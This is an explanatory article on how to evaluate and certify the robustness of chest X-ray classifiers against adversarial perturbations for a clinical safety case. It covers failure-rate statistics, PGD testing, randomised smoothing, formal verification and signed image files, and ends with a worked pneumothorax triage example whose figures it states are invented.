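If the attack would defeat the network on a share q of all the clinic's X-rays, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent X-rays is (1 − q)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent images, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
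| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the attack that the tester ran, with the same settings. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but does not make the attack better at finding failures. Suppose a stronger attack would defeat the network on 10 percent of X-rays. The tester could still run the weaker attack on 30,000 X-rays, find no failures and report a limit of 0.01 percent.

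The limit also depends on which images the tester counts. If only 30 of the 300 X-rays show a pneumothorax and the model misses none of them, the upper limit on the rate of missed disease is 9.5 percent. When some images fail, the score still has sampling error. A robust accuracy of 45 percent on 100 X-rays has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 55 percent.

Images from one patient are not independent. They show the same ribs and often the same disease, so a network that withstands the attack on one will probably withstand it on the others. If the 300 X-rays came from 100 patients, three from each, the tester might learn little more from them than from 100 X-rays, and the limit would be closer to 3 percent than to 1 percent.

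Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. With three images per patient and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 X-rays count as about 115, for a limit of 2.6 percent. But a test with no failures cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. It is safer to count patients instead of images, and to record a failure if the attack succeeds on any of a patient's images.

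The calculation also assumes that the developer did not use these images to choose the model. AMLAS calls for keeping verification data from the development team, because developers who can see it tend to fix the model's errors on those particular cases.

### Whether the search was strong enough

A convergence curve plots robust accuracy against the number of PGD steps. If accuracy is 62 percent after 10 steps, 51 after 20, 46 after 50 and 45 after both 100 and 200, more steps will probably not lower it further. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on everyday photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but that some models have needed a million.

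A flat curve of accuracy against PGD steps shows only that this search has stopped improving. If the model's gradients are masked, the curve could be flat at 90 percent from the first step, so the assessor also needs results from attacks that search differently.

### Changes outside the budget

Hawkins and colleagues warn that a network's stability when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how it will perform in rain. The hospital equivalent might be a patient who moves during the scan. Shifting an X-ray sideways by one pixel can change the values along the edge of a rib by far more than eight grey levels, although a radiologist would see the same picture.

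An attacker could also make larger changes that leave the image looking like an ordinary X-ray. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) examines whether an anatomically plausible image can make a classifier fail. The L-infinity limit was not designed to cover such changes, so a good PGD score is not evidence that a classifier can withstand them.

The manufacturer can support this premise by listing the accidental and deliberate changes that could happen in the clinic and stating which test covers each. Rotations, shifts and brightness changes each need a separate test.

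### Images that represent the clinic

AMLAS calls for data that match the place of use, such as X-rays from the models of machine that UK hospitals own, and for a check that the data cover all patient groups. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6 percent of its training data came from men. Robustness tests have often used narrow data too. All 16 chest X-ray papers that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed used a single image collection.

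For ordinary variation, the average case is more informative than the worst case. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) measures the probability that a model is still correct after a random change, and tests two networks that sort bowel tissue into nine types.

| Network | Defocus | Motion blur | Colour saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.03% | 40.20% | 77.03% |
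| ResNet-50 | 72.32% | 40.74% | 76.89% |

ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 90.68 percent on unaltered images, and motion blur more than halved it. ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on unaltered images but no better under changes in saturation.

Zhang and colleagues consider this measure more practical than worst-case robustness. They are right about scanner faults, provided the blur in the test is as severe and as common as the blur in the hospital. The measure does not show how well a model withstands an attacker, because an attacker does not choose changes at random.

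### Errors that reach the patient

The same model error can be harmless in one clinic and dangerous in another. Under AMLAS, a model's safety requirements therefore reflect who checks its output. In cancer screening, for example, the acceptable rates of missed disease and false alarms depend partly on whether a clinician reads each scan independently.

A manufacturer can't assume that the clinician will catch the errors. Hawkins and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, among the human factors to consider. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that methods like AMLAS can help make the model safe but do not fully address how clinicians interact with it.

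A safety assessment should test this premise with clinicians. Researchers could show them a mix of correct and wrong model outputs under normal time pressure and record how many errors the clinicians correct. The hospital could then trial the tool while clinicians still make every decision. Even accurate alerts can have unexpected effects. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* mentions a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury that showed possible harm in some settings.

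### Randomised smoothing

A proof that no allowed change to the image can alter the prediction removes the doubt about whether the search for an attack was strong enough. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof by replacing the network's single answer with a vote. The software runs the network on thousands of copies of the image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

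For two classes, the proof covers every change with an L2 length below

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower confidence limit on the winner's share of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts p into standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7 percent, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius r is 0.5. In the worst case, a change of length d lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by d/σ, so a change of length 0.5 would bring it to zero and tie the vote.

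The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so the hospital has to run the vote on real patients. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the software estimates the vote from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1 percent but calls even that too high for security-critical uses. That rate is a minor concern for a network that misreads 10 percent of unaltered X-rays.

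*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured certified accuracy on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its method, HyCAS, adds randomness inside the network and limits how quickly the outputs can change as the image changes.

| Method | Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
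|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.25 | 77.4% | 43.5% | 15.7% |
| Ordinary smoothing | 1.0 | 66.4% | 42.9% | 22.8% |
| HyCAS | 0.25 | 81.6% | 61.9% | 38.6% |
| HyCAS | 1.0 | 71.7% | 60.6% | 41.4% |

With more noise, a model can be certified against larger changes, but the X-rays become harder to read. Raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered HyCAS's accuracy at radius 0 by almost 10 points and raised its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by less than 3 points.

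The certified changes are also small. If the network's input has 50,176 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows all of them to change together by only 1.14 grey levels each. Covering all changes of two grey levels per pixel would take a radius of about 1.76.

Dhar and colleagues' result of 15.7 percent at radius 1.0 needs checking. They use 100,000 noisy runs per image by default, at 99.9 percent confidence. With that many runs, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 could certify a radius of only about 0.95, even if every run gave the same answer. Certifying a radius of 1.0 would have required about 218,000 runs per image.

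HyCAS was far more accurate under attack than its proofs guarantee, scoring 86.9 percent under a form of AutoAttack at 8/255. Proofs often understate robustness, but the attack may also have been weak. In the published procedure, the random parts of the network stay fixed while the attack runs, so the attack apparently did not average over the noise.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation. At one millisecond per run, 100,000 runs take 100 seconds for each X-ray. Using 1,000 runs takes only one second, but the largest radius that can be certified, which requires all runs to agree, falls from about 3.8σ to 2.5σ. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a direct calculation, which cut the computation per image nearly tenfold on everyday photographs. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate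 the vote in a single run.

Pramana and colleagues adapt smoothing to medical question answering by adding noise to the image and taking the most frequent answer. Their guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the wording of the question.

### Formal verification

Formal verification analyzes the network itself. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes it as proving that a property holds for every input in a chosen region. That region can be the same L-infinity ball that PGD searches, so the results of verification and PGD can be compared directly.

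A common technique tracks the range of possible values through the network. Suppose one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit in the network computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The software repeats this for every unit until it reaches the logits. If the lowest possible logit for the true class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

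The ranges are often too wide because the software treats linked values as if they varied independently. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it calculates that x − x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although x − x is always zero. These errors grow from layer to layer. *SoK* (2026) describes tools that split the region into smaller parts and calculate tighter ranges for each, which takes more time.

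Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that such methods need special training and too much time and memory for complex networks or large images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most formal methods work only on models much smaller than those used in practice. A safety assessment can therefore realistically require formal verification for a small network, but probably not for a large image model.

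### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows how far an image is from one with a different answer, but not whether the current answer is right. Cullen and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can receive a certificate too. If an intruder alters an image to hide a pneumothorax before the software runs, the software may certify "no finding" as stable. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but that requires known diagnoses, which are available in a test but not yet in the clinic.

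Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where adversarial examples cannot be. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. Certified accuracy has sampling error because each proof covers only one test image and the images close to it.

A model's confidence can change even when its diagnosis does not, which matters if software ranks patients by their scores. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on how far confidence can drift from accuracy, using 11 medical image collections and an L2 budget of 0.1. For vision transformers tested on data like those used to set the limits, the limits held in 90 to 99 percent of the confidence ranges checked. For a ResNet-18 tested on shifted data, the limits held in as few as 23 percent under some attacks.

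A true guarantee would have held every time, apart from sampling error. Fillioux and colleagues use the gradient at the original image to estimate how quickly confidence changes nearby. FGSM relies on the same approximation, so both methods can be wrong for the same reason. The limits Fillioux and colleagues report are useful estimates, but a safety case should not describe them as proofs.

### Tests, controls or comparisons

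The case for requiring an attack test before deployment is that tests on ordinary or noisy images would not reveal a model's vulnerability to these attacks. The test is cheap compared with a clinical trial, and manufacturers might avoid looking for the vulnerability if they are not required to.

A universal pass mark would be harder to defend. Manufacturers could tune their models to resist only the required attack, which can also happen by accident in FGSM training. They might also accept more misdiagnoses on unaltered inputs to reach the mark, which would be a poor trade where attacks are rare and do little damage.

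Others would rely mainly on system controls such as signed images. When a scanner captures an X-ray, it can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and sign the hash with a secret key. The AI software recomputes the hash before analyzing the image and rejects the file if the result differs from the signed hash. The signature is necessary because an intruder who could replace the image could also replace an unsigned hash.

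Signed hashes detect a one-level change to a single pixel as reliably as a swapped image or an erased tumour, and they don't lower diagnostic accuracy. Access controls limit who can reach the files, and human review can catch errors from any cause. AMLAS supports this approach by allowing less demanding requirements for the model where other parts of the system provide a backup.

Resizing or compressing an image changes its hash, so the software has to check the original file and protect every later step. Hashing does little to protect a clinic that accepts photographs from patients' phones, because a patient could edit a photograph before sending it.

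Other developers might use attacks only to compare versions of a model. They then don't have to decide what score is safe enough, and they make good use of the data by testing both versions with the same attack on the same images. Suppose a developer tests two versions on 300 X-rays. On 40 of them, only the old version withstands the attack, and on 10, only the new version does. If the versions were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, so the developer has good reason to investigate before releasing the new version.

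Comparing two versions of a model under attack can mislead if the new version masks its gradients, and it can't show that the better version is safe. An assessment should therefore require the attack test without setting a universal pass mark, and rely on system controls wherever the hospital can protect the image from capture to diagnosis. Where it can't, the assessment has to rely more on the attack results and the clinician's independent reading.

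### The evidence to request

An assessor could ask the manufacturer for the following evidence.

| Evidence | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could alter an image, where, with what access, and which error they would want |
| Budget | Grey levels in the stored file, HU or millivolts, with a clinician's judgement that the disease remains visible |
| FGSM | A quick screen at several budgets, never the only attack |
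| PGD | At least 10 random starts and a convergence curve |
| Gradient-free attack | At least one that uses only the predicted label |
| Adaptive attack | An attack on the whole product, including filters, detectors and thresholds |
| Types of error | Missed disease and false alarms at the clinic's threshold, counted by patient, with confidence limits |
| Patient groups | The same results by age, sex and other relevant groups |
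| Ordinary variation | Noise, blur, brightness and compression at levels found in the hospital |
| New sites | Accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| System controls | Attempts to get altered files past the checks |
| Updates | New results after every change to the model, its threshold or its image processing |

The threat model should include both a white-box attacker, as the worst case, and an attacker the hospital might actually face. Only five of the 16 papers in Ghamizi and colleagues' review tested an attacker with less than full access.

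Computing time is rarely a good reason to omit the attacks. PGD with 10 starts and 1,000 steps on 300 X-rays takes 3 million backward passes, or a little over eight hours at 100 passes a second. An attack that uses only predicted labels may need more than 100,000 queries per image, but each query needs only a forward pass. The adaptive attack takes more expert time, and someone outside the development team should design it.

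Results for small patient groups need their own confidence limits. If a group includes only 20 patients with a pneumothorax, a test with no failures is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. The manufacturer should report that uncertainty instead of merging the group into the overall score.

Under AMLAS, the deployment process is repeated after each update. For an attack test, the tester has to compute new adversarial examples on the updated network. Reusing the old ones would only test a transfer attack, which the new version could pass simply because it is vulnerable to different perturbations.

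### A pneumothorax triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants software that moves X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) to the top of the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists read flagged X-rays within 20 minutes and all others within four hours. The main hazard is that a patient with a pneumothorax waits up to four hours because the software did not flag the X-ray.

The manufacturer tests version 2.1 on one X-ray from each of 900 patients at three hospitals that supplied no training data. The attack budget is two grey levels on an 8-bit scale, or about 32 levels in the hospital's 12-bit files. The results are invented for this example.

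| Test | Pneumothorax flagged, out of 300 | False alarms, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered X-rays | 276 | 48 |
| Noise, blur and compression | 261 | 60 |
| FGSM | 213 | 102 |
| PGD, 10 starts | 171 | 144 |
| Worst result over all attacks | 165 | 150 |

The testers also alter signed files in ten different ways. The software rejects every altered file and sends it to a radiologist for urgent reading. Trying new ways to get past the check would be more useful than repeating the same ten alterations on thousands of files, because software that wrongly accepts one kind of altered file will probably accept it every time.

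The evidence supports this claim:

> In version 2.1, the signature check stopped all ten kinds of alteration that the testers made after the scanner signed the X-ray. Someone who can alter an X-ray before signing, by up to two grey levels, can make the tool miss a pneumothorax that it would otherwise flag. This happened in 111 of 276 test cases. Radiologists still read every unflagged X-ray within four hours.

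It does not support this one:

> The tool is robust to adversarial attack and will flag at least 55 percent of pneumothoraces.

The 55 percent figure is a maximum because it is based on the 165 X-rays that survived every attack in the test. The unsupported claim treats it as a minimum and applies it to attacks and hospitals outside the test.

The hospital still has to decide whether a four-hour wait is acceptable, because some patients with a pneumothorax could deteriorate sooner. It could set a shorter limit for anyone with chest pain or breathlessness, whether or not the tool flags the X-ray. This would also help patients like the 24 whose pneumothorax the tool missed without any attack. If the hospital used the tool to send patients home before a radiologist had read their X-rays, it would need a new safety case, because the current one relies on a radiologist reading every image.
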